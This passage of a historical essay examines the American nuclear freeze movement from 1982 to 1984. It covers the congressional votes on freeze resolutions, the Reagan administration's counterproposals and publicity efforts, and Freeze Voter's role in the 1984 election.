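The full House took up the committee's resolution on 5 August 1982. William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, offered a substitute for the entire text. His version supported START, urged an agreement to freeze strategic forces "at equal and substantially reduced levels", and reaffirmed a law against agreements that would leave the United States with inferior forces. It won by 204 votes to 202 (Voteview, *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 590*, 1982), so it would have failed on a tie if one member had switched sides.

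Reagan had objected that the committee's version would leave dangerous imbalances in place and bring back SALT II. He spent part of the day lobbying members. "We've just won it 204 to 202," he wrote in his diary (Reagan Foundation, 1982). The Soviet news agency TASS accused his administration of "scare tactics and blackmail". On the same day, the United States exploded a nuclear bomb under the Nevada desert, its eleventh test of the year according to Time's *START*.

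The freeze's supporters then tried to send the resolution back to committee and lost, 175–229, and the House passed Broomfield's substitute, 273–125. Those figures show how many members wanted to be on record for some kind of freeze. At least 40 of the 273 must have just voted against the substitute, even if everyone who had voted for it or missed that vote supported final passage.

The narrow defeat encouraged the movement. Political analysts had expected a wider margin, and the Democratic Party had endorsed the freeze in July. After the November elections, supporters claimed a net gain of 20 to 30 House seats, according to the National Academies survey.

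### Forty-two hours on the floor

Clement Zablocki, the Wisconsin Democrat who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sponsored the new resolution in 1983. His committee heard thirteen witnesses and finished its work on the text on 8 March, according to its published record, *Calling for a mutual and verifiable freeze* (1983). The resolution called for START to pursue first an immediate, mutual and verifiable freeze, and then reductions. It also proposed merging the separate talks on medium-range missiles in Europe into START.

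When debate began in mid-March, opponents tried to let Reagan choose between negotiating a freeze and negotiating his own reductions, but lost 215 to 209. Samuel Stratton, a Democrat who had worked with Broomfield the year before, then proposed exempting the MX, the B-1 bomber and other new weapons from the freeze, and lost 226 to 195. NZPA-Reuter's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea* described an angry debate in which Markey told opponents they were welcome to want first-strike weapons, but "We don't want to build them."

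The first of these votes is the most similar to the August 1982 vote. The freeze side, which lost by two votes in 1982, won this one by six. The questions were not identical, but if the elections had really brought 20 to 30 new supporters, one would expect a much larger change.

The House then got stuck for weeks, partly over whether the resolution would bind the president. Zablocki had introduced it as a joint resolution, a form that normally becomes law if the president signs it, but its supporters mostly presented it as a statement of policy. Mackay, in *The nuclear freeze resolution*, reported that Henry Hyde, the Illinois Republican who led the opposition on the floor, pictured Zablocki standing on two stools marked "binding" and "not binding" as they slid apart. Robert Michel, the Republican leader, compared grasping the resolution to trying to embrace "50 pounds of jello" and said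 that after thirteen hours of debate its sponsors no longer knew what it meant.

The confusion helped the opponents, who, in the National Academies' account, set out to delay the resolution and load it with so many amendments that a simple demand would lose its force. On 21 April the Democratic leadership responded with a motion to shorten debate on a central part of the text. It passed by 214 to 194 and disposed of about 40 pending amendments. According to *Nuclear freeze nears a final vote in House* (1983), an Associated Press report printed in the Oregon Daily Emerald, all 214 votes for the motion came from Democrats, while 34 Democrats joined 160 Republicans against it. The Speaker, Thomas "Tip" O'Neill, still insisted that the freeze was "not a Democratic issue".

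On 4 May the opponents won the change they most wanted, the Levitas amendment, which passed by 221 to 203. Named after the Georgia Democrat Elliott Levitas, it required that the reductions following a freeze happen within a "reasonable specified period of time", which the negotiators would set. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*, supporters and opponents agreed that the freeze would end if the two countries missed the deadline.

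Forsberg had proposed the freeze as a first step worth having even if nothing followed it. The Levitas amendment made it temporary. A government that disliked the freeze could refuse to agree on reductions, wait for the deadline and start building again. Sponsors could fairly reply that the freeze still came before reductions, the point they had lost in 1982, and that a "reasonable" period might be a long one.

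With the amendment in place, the opponents agreed to a final vote, and the House passed the resolution that night by 278 to 149. The margin of 129 exceeded the 50 to 100 that O'Neill had predicted. But at least 64 members must have voted for both the Levitas amendment and the resolution, so the large majority partly reflects how much easier the text had become to support. The vote was the freeze campaign's biggest victory in Congress, but its main opponents were taking credit for the text. Michel declared that "the pure 'freeze' has lost." The next day, in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1983), Reagan welcomed the Levitas amendment but said he could not support the resolution, which he called inconsistent for demanding both a freeze and a stable balance.

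### What remained of the Call

The table compares Forsberg's version of the freeze, set out in the Call and her *Scientific American* article, with the resolution the House passed. The House provisions come from the partial text in the National Academies survey and the summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983).

| | Forsberg | The House, 4 May 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Main demand | Both countries adopt a mutual freeze | Negotiators pursue a freeze and decide "when and how" to achieve it |
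| Activities covered | Testing, production and deployment | The same |
| Balance of forces | Parity exists, so both can stop | Talks must maintain "essential equivalence" now and in future |
| Replacing old weapons | Same type only | One for one, same type only |
| Submarines | Replacement allowed, with existing missiles | Not counted as delivery systems |
| Air defence and anti-submarine warfare | Outside the freeze | Air defences against nuclear bombers, and threats to missile submarines, inside it |
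| Verification | Satellites and on-site inspection | The same, with inspection "as appropriate" |
| Before both sides agree | No list of exemptions | New American weapons, including NATO's missiles for Europe, may go ahead |
| Reductions | A later step, with no deadline | By a deadline, or the freeze ends |

Much of Forsberg's design survived, including the provision allowing weapons to be replaced by others of the same type. The House also covered air defences and anti-submarine warfare, which met the objections of critics who had wanted them included. This made the freeze fairer to American forces but harder to negotiate and verify, because inspectors would have to monitor radars, interceptors and ships that carried no nuclear weapons.

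The House also added assurances about American strength, including a call for a vigorous research programme to protect the nuclear deterrent. According to the National Academies, this was meant to ensure that American forces would not be limited to levels inferior to the Soviet Union's. Voteview's summary has "superiority" instead, which would contradict a resolution based on equivalence. The National Academies' version is more likely to be correct, since it fits the rest of the text and the law that Broomfield had cited.

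The permission to keep building new weapons before an agreement was more important, though its formal effect was smaller than it seems. A bilateral freeze would not have bound the United States until the Soviet Union accepted it, so Forsberg's version would not have stopped the MX in 1983 either. But many people had supported the freeze because they wanted Congress to stop the next generation of weapons, and the House had now stated that its resolution was no reason to do so. Lowenthal and Freedman put the projected cost of Reagan's strategic programme at $180.2 billion from 1982 to 1987, and estimated that a freeze would affect at least $14.47 billion of the $23.1 billion requested for strategic forces in 1983.

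### The freeze and the MX

On 24 May, twenty days after the freeze vote, the House backed the recommendations of the Scowcroft Commission, a presidential panel that supported deploying the MX missile. The vote cleared the way for Congress to fund the missile. In a statement, Reagan thanked members of both parties for "a wise, courageous step forward for America" (Reagan Library, 1983).

Some members voted for both the freeze and the MX missile. On 4 May, all but 157 of the 435 House members had voted for the freeze. If turnout on the MX was about the same, the missile needed about 214 votes to win, so at least 57 or so must have come from members who had voted for the freeze, about one in five of its supporters. The number was higher if any of the freeze's opponents also opposed the MX.

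These members had a defense. The resolution expressly allowed new weapons until the Soviet Union agreed to stop, and a member who believed in bargaining chips could think that funding the MX would help secure that agreement. But the MX had done more than any other weapon to make a freeze seem urgent. Maar argues that politicians used the freeze's popularity to win elections while watering down the resolution, and the two votes in May are good evidence for this. The votes do not show whether this conduct also contributed to the movement's decline.

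The freeze arguably also restrained the administration. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, told Wittner years later that officials had feared the movement "could undermine congressional support" for new nuclear weapons. They had some reason to worry. In spring 1982 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to remove $2.1 billion for deploying the first 40 MX missiles, and Time linked weakening support for Reagan's build-up partly to antinuclear feeling. Over the following years, Congress and the administration reduced the planned MX force from 200 missiles to 50. Cortright partly credits the Campaign to Stop the MX, which ran alongside the freeze campaign.

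However, the administration had not decided where to put the MX, and critics thought missiles in existing silos would be easy targets. Lowenthal and Freedman treated the early opposition to the MX in Congress as unrelated to the freeze. Members who had no interest in Forsberg's proposal could still object to spending billions on a vulnerable missile.

Cortright himself concludes that the House resolution did nothing substantive to restrain the build-up. That seems right, since the resolution never became law and allowed the build-up to continue. Any constraint came from members' fear of voters who wanted progress on arms control. Members could satisfy those voters in several ways, and supporting the freeze was one of the easiest.

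### The Senate

The resolution had little chance in the Senate, where Republicans held the majority. Some senators were unhappy with both the freeze and Reagan's START proposals, which they thought one-sided, and developed a compromise called the "build-down". Its first version required a country to retire two old warheads for every new one it deployed. This would reduce the total number of warheads while letting both sides modernise, whereas a freeze would hold the total steady and stop modernisation.

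In September 1983 the Foreign Relations Committee could not find a majority for either proposal and sent both to the floor without endorsing them. Kennedy then offered the freeze as an amendment to a bill raising the government's debt limit. On 31 October the Senate voted 58–40 to table it, which kills an amendment without a direct vote on its merits. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983) called this a major victory for Reagan and the Senate's first vote on the freeze. Supporters had expected to lose, but they wanted every senator on record before the election year.

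The build-down gave senators who had rejected the freeze something else to support. The Senate voted 84–13 against tabling it, on the understanding that its sponsors would then withdraw it, so the proposal never came to a vote. By then the administration had already put a more detailed version into its START position. The administration's adoption of the build-down is better evidence of congressional influence than anything in the House resolution because it changed what American negotiators proposed, but the senators had used their influence to get an alternative to the freeze.

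In December 1983 the freeze campaign's national conference tried to stop members of Congress from supporting a freeze while funding new weapons. It decided to ask Congress to cut off money for testing nuclear warheads, and for testing and deploying new ballistic missiles and anti-satellite weapons, as long as the Soviet Union stopped the same activities. Members could no longer support the campaign's proposal and also vote for the MX missile, and the National Academies survey found that the number of freeze supporters in Congress fell as a result.

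On 5 October 1984, a month before the presidential election, Kennedy offered his broader version in the Senate again, on another debt bill. It lost by 55 to 42, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 654* (1984), but won two more votes than it had a year earlier.

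## The Reagan administration's response, 1982–1984

While Congress argued over the wording of a freeze, the White House tried to win back the voters who wanted one. According to Santese's *The SDI* (2023), officials had worried more about the European protests against NATO's new missiles until the end of 1981. The Kennedy–Hatfield resolution of March 1982 changed that by bringing the American movement national news coverage. David Gergen, the White House communications director, recalled that many colleagues saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program" (quoted in Wittner).

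### The April memos

Red Cavaney worked in the Office of Public Liaison, which handled the White House's relations with outside groups. On 16 April 1982 he warned Michael Deaver, the deputy chief of staff, that the freeze could crowd out "virtually everything other than jobs" in public debate. He thought it would be extremely difficult to "totally neutralize" the movement, so he proposed reducing its intensity by working through the news media and friendly think tanks. Maar reports that he advised against deriding the movement's supporters, because their beliefs might be "strongly rooted in the morals of the argument".

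Cavaney only partly understood the freeze's supporters. Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, quotes him predicting summer demonstrations because so many people would be unemployed or on holiday from college in hot weather. His explanation leaves out the fear of nuclear war, which most marchers would have given as their reason.

William Clark, the national security adviser, set out a fuller plan on 22 April. He called the issue perhaps the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". He wanted Reagan to announce new arms-control proposals and trained speakers to defend them. Ideally, a special adviser of Henry Kissinger's stature would run the effort. Clark did not want to make enemies of Billy Graham, the Catholic bishops or "the Mayor of Pella, Iowa". He thought the public was right to be afraid, and that the administration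 had to persuade people that its policies were the best answer to that fear.

Clark's memo, in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze/Nuclear Policy (3)* (2021), suggests that he was willing to let the activists know of the White House's interest, although Maar writes that he wanted to hide it. The memo says "should be be kept secret", but Clark almost certainly meant "should not be kept secret". He went on to recommend meeting some of the activists in public and making the effort known "without fanfare", since it would leak anyway.

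Clark also wrote that he did not expect to solve the problem by asking the bureaucracy for fact sheets. Four days later he called a meeting for 28 April and asked the State Department, the Pentagon and the arms control agency to answer twenty questions under the heading "Fact sheets". None of the questions mentioned a freeze. Many concerned the consequences of relying less on nuclear weapons, a subject closer to a different proposal, which four former officials had just made in *Foreign Affairs*, that NATO consider renouncing the first use of nuclear weapons.

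On the day of the meeting James Baker, the chief of staff, put Gergen in charge of publicity and Robert McFarlane, then Clark's deputy, in charge of policy. By 28 May, Gergen reported, the two were chairing a Public Affairs Group on Nuclear Issues, which Maar describes as an "anti-freeze" group. Santese calls the main committee the Nuclear Arms Control Information Policy Group. McFarlane remembered chairing a body that included the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the U.S. Information Agency. He told its members to travel the country and speak against the freeze. These were probably overlapping committees, or one committee under several names.

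Baker's assistant James Cicconi thought speeches would not be enough. He argued that unless the administration adopted "freeze language", it would "not succeed in co-opting any significant part of the freeze movement". Reagan had already partly done this on 31 March by endorsing the Jackson–Warner resolution, which called for a freeze at lower levels after a build-up. The administration still had people to win over. In an April poll by NBC News and the Associated Press, 74 per cent favoured a bilateral freeze, but 56 per cent had not yet formed an opinion of Reagan's disarmament policies.

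The memos are better evidence that the White House was alarmed than that it organized its response well. The administration denied that it was campaigning against the state referendums, but Elizabeth Dole, who directed the Office of Public Liaison, kept notes on a "Wisconsin Anti Freeze Effort" that involved calls and letters to the governor, newspaper articles and visiting speakers. Three-quarters of Wisconsin's voters approved the freeze anyway. On 23 November, seven months after Clark's memo, Dole was still asking Baker to get the White House's liaison and policy offices to work together.

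### Foreign agents and the "evil empire"

The folder with Clark's memo also contains an unsigned draft about the movement. It recommended that officials investigate possible Communist support but accuse nobody without good evidence, because a witch hunt would "almost certainly fail".

In early October 1982, Reagan told veterans' groups that people who wanted "the weakening of America" were manipulating honest supporters of the freeze. On 11 November, nine days after the state votes on the freeze, he told a press conference that "foreign agents" had helped to "instigate" the movement and that there was "plenty of evidence". He cited two articles in *Reader's Digest* and a report by the House Intelligence Committee. Edward Boland, the Democrat who chaired the committee, answered that FBI and CIA officials had found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed or manipulated the movement.

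In December Reagan repeated the charge in more detail. He maintained that the Communist-dominated World Peace Council had started the freeze and that Brezhnev had been the first to propose it, on 21 February 1981. But Forsberg had published the Call ten months earlier, and people in western Massachusetts had already voted on the freeze.

In March 1983 the government released a declassified version of the FBI's report, which concluded that the Soviet Union did not "directly control or manipulate" the movement. This finding doesn't rule out Soviet attempts to influence it, and Moscow certainly hoped that Western protesters would stop NATO's missiles. The National Security Council staff kept a file on the question, *Soviet Active Measures and the Freeze*, which is held at the Reagan Library ("active measures" are covert influence operations). A five-page memo in the file was still classified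 in 2016, so the public evidence is incomplete. Still, neither Reagan nor the FBI produced any evidence for his claim that foreigners helped create the movement.

Reagan also disputed the idea that the United States and the Soviet Union were at parity. In a televised address on 22 November 1982, he used charts of defence spending to argue that "while the Soviet Union has raced, we have not" (Reagan Library, 1982). This was a fairer argument against the freeze, since its supporters did rely on parity.

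Reagan's best-known attack on the freeze came on 8 March 1983, the day the House Foreign Affairs Committee finished work on its freeze resolution. Speaking to the National Association of Evangelicals in Orlando, Florida, he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and said he would agree to a freeze "if only we could freeze the Soviets' global desires". He presented the arms race as part of a struggle between good and evil, which made neutrality between the superpowers look like a moral failure. But supporting a freeze did not require believing that the two governments were morally equal.

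The choice of audience followed from advice that Cavaney had given McFarlane in April 1982. Cavaney expected "virtually all" evangelicals to take the administration's side and hoped they would offset the Catholic bishops. Polling later showed he was badly wrong. In May 1983, two months after the Orlando speech, more than 2,000 evangelicals attended a conference on peacemaking in Pasadena, California. Its sponsors included Reagan's church, Bel Air Presbyterian.

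### "I'm with you"

Reagan had begun to sound more like the movement almost a year before he spoke in Orlando. In a radio address on 17 April 1982, he said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told those who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you" (Reagan Library, 1982). The address was deliberately timed for the day before Ground Zero Week began. Clark praised it as "perfectly timed" to present Reagan's views at the start of the week "rather than in reaction to it".

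Reagan conceded nothing on the freeze in the address. He said a freeze would be fine if the two sides were equal, but that they were not. He asked listeners to support American rearmament as the way to get the Soviet Union to negotiate. He also presented the sentence about nuclear war as something every president of the nuclear age had recognised. But he kept repeating the sentence, which contradicted the impression he and his officials had given in 1981 when they talked about limited nuclear war.

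The administration treated the Catholic bishops similarly. In April 1982 Thomas Melady, a Catholic academic at the Education Department, urged Baker to "seize the peace initiative" among Catholics before the bishops turned them against Reagan's policy. In August Reagan told a Catholic audience in Hartford, Connecticut, that they were second to none in seeking peace through arms control, and called the freeze movement's ideas "obsolete" and "sterile". The audience applauded him warmly on abortion and school prayer but only mildly on nuclear deterrence.

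When the bishops persisted with their pastoral letter, officials stayed polite and kept claiming to agree with it, although Reagan was asking Congress to fund several of the new weapons the bishops wanted to stop.

A memo of December 1982 recommended using "THE ABORTION ISSUE" to divide the bishops and warned of heavier losses among Catholic voters in 1984. Peterson says the administration's preferred way to weaken the movement was to appeal to shared positions on social issues. His main evidence on abortion is this memo, which Maar describes as anonymous, so it is better evidence that someone in or near the White House had the idea than that it was settled policy. But it does show how directly people there connected the freeze with Reagan's re-election.

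### Four counterproposals

Reagan could not answer the freeze movement for long with speeches alone, because its supporters had a concrete proposal. By the end of 1983 he had offered four proposals of his own.

| Proposal | Terms | Claimed advantage over a freeze | Position at the end of 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero option, 18 November 1981 | NATO cancels its new missiles if the Soviet Union dismantles its medium-range ones | Removes the SS-20s, which a freeze would leave in place | Moscow had refused, and NATO was deploying |
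| START, 9 May 1982 | Deep cuts, especially in land-based missiles | Reduces arsenals first | Talks suspended since December 1983 |
| SDI, 23 March 1983 | Research into defences against missiles | Protects people without relying on Soviet promises | Research continuing |
| Build-down, October 1983 | Each side retires more warheads than it adds | Lets both sides modernise as their totals fall | Part of the American position in the suspended talks |

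Reagan proposed the zero option in November 1981, when the American freeze movement was still too small to have prompted it. He directed it at Europe and timed the speech for European audiences. McFarlane later called it "key to dealing with that popular, street-level criticism", according to Wittner's account for the History News Network. Its main author, the Pentagon official Richard Perle, expected Moscow to refuse and wanted the propaganda victory. In July 1982 the American negotiator Paul Nitze worked out a compromise with his Soviet counterpart on a walk in the woods near Geneva, but Washington rejected it. Reagan first departed from zero-for-zero in March 1983, when he proposed that each side could keep 300 warheads for the time being. By then allied governments, as well as protesters, were putting pressure on him.

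The START proposal has a clearer connection with the freeze. Reagan announced it at Eureka College less than two weeks after Clark's committee first met. Santese argues that he had to do so before finishing the build-up he considered necessary for negotiation. She quotes a memo of 27 March from the arms control agency to Clark about presenting the decision to start talks as "a normal incident in the process of Government", which suggests that the decision was not routine. The proposed cuts would have fallen mainly on the Soviet Union, and the journalist Strobe Talbott suggested that "STALL" would be a more accurate acronym.

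The build-down proposal came from the Senate. Under its original two-for-one ratio, the United States would have had to retire twenty older warheads to deploy one ten-warhead MX missile. In his *Radio Address to the Nation on Arms Control and Reduction* on 22 October 1983, Reagan said that no issue had taken up more of his time than arms reduction.

SDI was the most ambitious of the four. In a televised address on 23 March 1983, fifteen days after his "evil empire" speech and a week after the House began debating the freeze, Reagan called on scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Los Angeles Times' *Address on Defense and National Security* suggests that most of the speech dealt with the more familiar subjects of the need to maintain deterrence and Soviet missiles that could destroy nearly all American ones on the ground. Reagan then asked what would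 happen if people could live without depending on the threat of retaliation, and spoke of eliminating nuclear weapons altogether.

Supporters of missile defence had seen for months that it could be used against the freeze movement. The physicist Edward Teller wrote to Reagan in July 1982 that missile defence would be "a uniquely effective reply" to advocates of the freeze. Gregory Fossedal of the Heritage Foundation predicted that a satellite-based system called High Frontier would turn the movement "inside out". A freeze depended on verification, whereas a working defence would protect Americans whatever the Soviet Union did. Many scientists doubted that anyone could build one, but voters frightened of nuclear war might still prefer a promise of protection to a promise that the danger would stop growing.

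The freeze campaign found SDI hard to oppose. It warned that the programme would break the 1972 treaty on anti-missile systems and start an arms race in space. But in 1983 SDI was only research, and campaign leaders thought it too abstract to draw people to protests. They added it to their fact sheets and spent most of their effort that year on the freeze and the European missiles. Forsberg's proposal also left missile defences to the 1972 treaty, so a voter could support both a freeze and research into missile defence.

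Maar argues that SDI took away the movement's momentum and suggests that the movement may never have recovered. The immediate evidence does not support this. Six weeks after the speech, the House passed its freeze resolution by a large majority, and support for the freeze in polls was almost the same in 1983 as in 1982. If SDI harmed the movement, it did so more slowly, by giving the public a different nuclear proposal to argue about. Gallup last asked about the freeze in September 1984, and pollsters then asked about SDI instead. That is consistent with public debate moving slowly from the freeze to SDI, though pollsters also drop questions about movements that are fading for other reasons.

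### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a $7 million film about a nuclear attack and its effects on the people of Lawrence, Kansas. The Pentagon had planned to cooperate but withdrew after officials read the script, and some advertisers pulled out. ABC shortened the film and, according to Maar, gave in to outside pressure by removing a scene in which the war is set off by a Pershing II missile bound for Europe, a type NATO was about to deploy.

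*Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) estimates that about 100 million people watched *The Day After*. The film was on in 46 per cent of all households with a television (its rating) and 62 per cent of those using one at the time (its share). *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) puts the audience at over 80 million. Ratings count households, so the number of viewers depends partly on how many people one assumes watched each set.

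Reagan had seen the film at Camp David about a month earlier. He wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, connects this viewing with a reversal in Reagan's policy that made the world safer. But Reagan concluded in the same diary entry, as quoted in Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers*, that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent and to see there is never a nuclear war". That was already his policy. He had also been saying for eighteen months that nobody could win a nuclear war, and had announced SDI seven months before he saw the film. The film may have strengthened his feelings, but it cannot have been the origin of those statements or of SDI.

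Reagan's staff treated the broadcast as a publicity problem and listed 26 possible responses. Nobody proposed disputing the film's depiction of nuclear war. Gergen wanted to focus discussion on the question "How do we prevent a nuclear holocaust?" and present support for Reagan's policies of deterrence and arms reduction as the answer. George Shultz, the secretary of state, gave an interview on ABC right after the film. Reagan hoped Shultz would "take it over" and say the film showed why the administration should continue its current policies.

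Maar describes the rest of the effort from Gergen's report to Reagan:

- Officials appeared widely on radio and television and placed six opinion articles in newspapers.
- Twenty volunteers answered telephone calls from the public, and the Pentagon had a separate line for talk shows looking for a guest.
- Citizens for America, a conservative lobbying group, sent talking points to its chairmen in each congressional district, and they held 110 press conferences the next morning.
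- High Frontier, which by then was also the name of a group promoting missile defence, offered a film of its own, to be shown by at least 40 stations.

Gergen congratulated everyone on a "first rate job". The administration had struggled to coordinate its offices in 1982, so this was a considerable improvement, though this time it had weeks to prepare for a single evening.

Many people had expected the film *The Day After* to turn the public against the arms race. Crossen and colleagues tested this with national telephone surveys on the evening of the broadcast, before and after the film. William Adams, one of the researchers, found that it hardly changed viewers' opinions, according to a report by the Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987) on *Amerika*, a later television series that had similarly little effect.

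In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed the same people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. They asked how much nuclear war was on respondents' minds and whether respondents thought their own political actions could help prevent it. They wrote that their results contradicted the impression the opinion polls had given.

Both studies could be right. Most Americans already favoured a freeze and feared nuclear war, so the film could have made them think about the subject more without changing their support for a freeze. Neither method can isolate the film's effect, because viewers also saw Shultz, the opinion articles and weeks of news coverage. The administration's response may have reduced the film's effect, or the film may have had little effect to begin with.

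### A softer tone in 1984

Reagan gave his most conciliatory speech on 16 January 1984. He spoke of compromise with the Soviet Union and imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sharing a room with an American couple, Jim and Sally, with no language barrier. He asked whether they would debate their governments' differences or compare notes about their children and their work. One member of his staff asked, "Who wrote this shit?", according to Maar.

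Nine days later, in his State of the Union address, Reagan repeated that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Council for a Livable World's *Reagan on Nuclear War* quotes the line from that address, but he had already said it nearly two years earlier. The way he spoke about the Soviet government had changed more, though not consistently. In August, while testing a microphone, he joked that he had outlawed Russia and that bombing would begin in five minutes.

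The administration had an obvious electoral reason for its new tone. In an interview quoted in Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, McFarlane recalled that the White House had considered the freeze "a serious partisan political threat" that could affect the 1984 election. Reagan's approval rating had fallen to 35 per cent in January 1983, mainly because of the recession, and his party had lost Catholic votes in the midterm elections. Peterson concludes that Reagan hated the idea of political defeat even more than that of nuclear war. The dates fit this view well. Reagan gave the "I'm with you" address the day before Ground Zero Week, proposed START during a congressional debate about the freeze, and announced SDI before important votes on the freeze and the MX.

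The other view is that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons since 1945, when he belonged to a group that favoured international control of atomic energy. The Heritage Foundation's *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* traces SDI to this conviction and to a wish to rescue people that dated from his youth as a lifeguard. His opposition to earlier arms-control treaties is consistent with this view, because he objected that they limited the growth of arsenals without reducing them. His actions as president are harder to reconcile with it, since through the end of 1984 he kept asking for new nuclear weapons and made no agreement to reduce any. His defenders reply that he thought a build-up would lead the Soviet Union to accept reductions, as he said at the time.

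A remark Reagan made to Shultz in autumn 1983 gives some support to both views. He said that if things got "hotter and hotter" and "arms control remains an issue", perhaps he should go to see the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and "propose eliminating all nuclear weapons". Shultz was appalled. Reagan said this in private, and no campaign adviser had asked for an idea that radical, so it is good evidence that he took abolition seriously. But he raised it as something to do if arms control remained an issue, which suggests he was thinking about political pressure. Most likely, the movement and the approaching election affected when Reagan made his proposals, and his own dislike of nuclear weapons made some of them more radical than his advisers wanted.

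On 28 September 1984, less than six weeks before the election, Reagan received the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, at the White House. It was Reagan's first meeting with a senior member of the Soviet leadership since taking office. Soviet negotiators had left the talks on missiles in Europe in November 1983, when the first Pershing IIs arrived in West Germany, and the two men did not agree to resume them. But the meeting made it harder for Democrats to tell voters that Reagan would not talk to Moscow.

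## The 1984 election and the fall in attention

Forsberg and Sommaripa had left elections to the last stage of their four-year plan, and the campaign turned to electoral work in mid-1983. The House had just passed a resolution that did not stop any weapons, and the Senate was unlikely to pass even that. Freeze leaders increasingly thought they would have to replace politicians as well as lobby them.

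### Freeze Voter '84

In June 1983, at the national campaign's convention in St. Louis, freeze activists founded Freeze Voter '84, a political action committee, which is a group that raises and spends money on elections. The law required any group planning to spend more than $1,000 on electing or defeating a federal candidate to register as one, so Freeze Voter was separate from the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign. Its office was in Washington, and Forsberg was president of its board. Langille (1984), in *US, Canada to make peace an election issue*, quoted its promise: "We're going to change the politicians."

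The organisers relied on door-to-door canvassing. Teams of ten volunteers would meet on a Saturday morning, train briefly and spend the day in one neighbourhood, recruiting voters, donors and more volunteers. The organisers planned ten of these days, one every four weeks, so that the teams could find the most receptive neighbourhoods early and concentrate on them before the election. Freeze Voter hoped to build a "Freeze Force" of a million volunteers and contributors.

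It planned to pay for organisers and voter registration, and to lend campaigns its volunteers, pollsters and speech writers, rather than give money directly to candidates. It looked for close races in which the candidates clearly disagreed about the freeze and many local voters supported it. It also favoured members of Congress who sat on committees that dealt with defence spending or foreign relations.

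Freeze Voter began with no budget, office or staff. By election day, according to the Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *Freeze Voter Records*, it had 20 full-time employees in its national office, 40 affiliated committees in 32 states, and 20,000 volunteers. It had raised nearly $3.5 million, making it the thirteenth-largest political action committee in the country, excluding those of unions and corporations. Its original target was $2 million, including $500,000 for the state committees. For comparison, Maar reports that the 1982 California campaign spent about $2 million on advertisements for a single ballot measure.

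The number of volunteers was less impressive. It was far below the target of a million, though that target had included donors, and about the same as Forsberg's estimate of how many people had collected signatures for the freeze petitions. If both estimates are roughly right, the movement still had its active core in 1984 but had not enlarged it much.

### The Democrats and the platform

The freeze was popular with the Democrats who wanted to run against Reagan. Langille wrote that the movement had made all of them state positions on weapons questions that reporters would have ignored in earlier campaigns. The two leading candidates, Senator Gary Hart and former vice president Walter Mondale, took positions that suited the movement. Freeze Voter put off endorsing either until its organisers could agree on a candidate. According to Maar, the movement's activists supported the civil rights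 leader Jesse Jackson in the primaries, while its pragmatists supported Mondale.

Mondale won the Democratic nomination. More than 150 Freeze Voter activists were delegates at the convention, and the party put the freeze in its platform. The Swarthmore College Peace Collection credits Freeze Voter with a major part in the platform's strong section on arms control. Freeze Voter may have played that part, but its delegates were working with a party that had already endorsed the freeze in 1982.

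The Democratic platform did not make the freeze a central issue in the election. Maar writes that Mondale failed to make arms control a defining issue and that the Democratic Party was lukewarm about the freeze. Meanwhile, Reagan was talking about peace and had met Gromyko.

### What the voters did

Reagan won by 525 electoral votes to 13. *Voter mix is key to Reagan win* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1984) reported ABC News exit polls in which about 16 per cent of voters had the freeze in mind, and two-thirds of them voted for Mondale. Those Mondale voters made up about 11 per cent of the electorate and roughly a quarter of his vote. Among voters who did not have the freeze in mind, he won only about 36 per cent.

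The voters who cared most about the freeze were probably more Democratic to begin with, so the issue did not necessarily win Mondale their votes. Abortion helped Reagan about as much as any help the freeze gave Mondale. About 15 per cent of voters called abortion very important, and two-thirds of them chose Reagan. Many people who voted on defence wanted the opposite of a freeze. Reagan's enthusiasm for military strength was crucial to 18 per cent of his supporters, and another 11 per cent cited his tough foreign policy. Nearly half of all voters felt better off than four years earlier, and they preferred Reagan by 84 to 15 per cent.

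Reagan must have won many votes from people who told pollsters they supported the freeze. Langille put national support at 70 per cent in spring 1984, and Reagan won nearly 59 per cent of the vote. If voters held the same views as the general public, at least 28 per cent of them both favoured a freeze and voted for Reagan, which would be nearly half of his supporters. The same thing had happened on a much smaller scale in western Massachusetts in 1980.

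The candidates Freeze Voter backed for Congress did better. They won four of the eight Senate races it targeted and 25 of the 35 House races. The new senators it had supported included Tom Harkin of Iowa and Paul Simon of Illinois, both Democrats. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Freeze Activists Warm to Task Ahead* (1985) reported that the group also claimed a part in the re-election of Mark Hatfield, the Republican who had sponsored the freeze in the Senate. Suzy Marks, who chaired its Southern California affiliate, said that Representative George Brown attributed his re-election to Freeze Voter, whose volunteers had put up 1,000 yard signs for him.

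Those results are hard to judge. Freeze Voter's House candidates included sitting members such as Gerry Studds and Marcy Kaptur, and incumbents usually win. But the group meant to choose close races, where organised volunteers are most likely to make a difference. Some observers had hoped that it would gain a dozen House seats and perhaps end Republican control of the Senate, but the Republicans kept their majority there.

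### Support held up

Support for the freeze had not fallen before Mondale's defeat. Langille's figure of 70 per cent is close to the 1983 average that Wittner reports from five polls, which was 72 per cent in favour and 20 per cent against. Fiske's review of more than 50 studies, *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), put support for a mutual freeze at 77 per cent, with few differences by sex, age, income or education. Her figure comes from a separate study, so it doesn't show that support rose.

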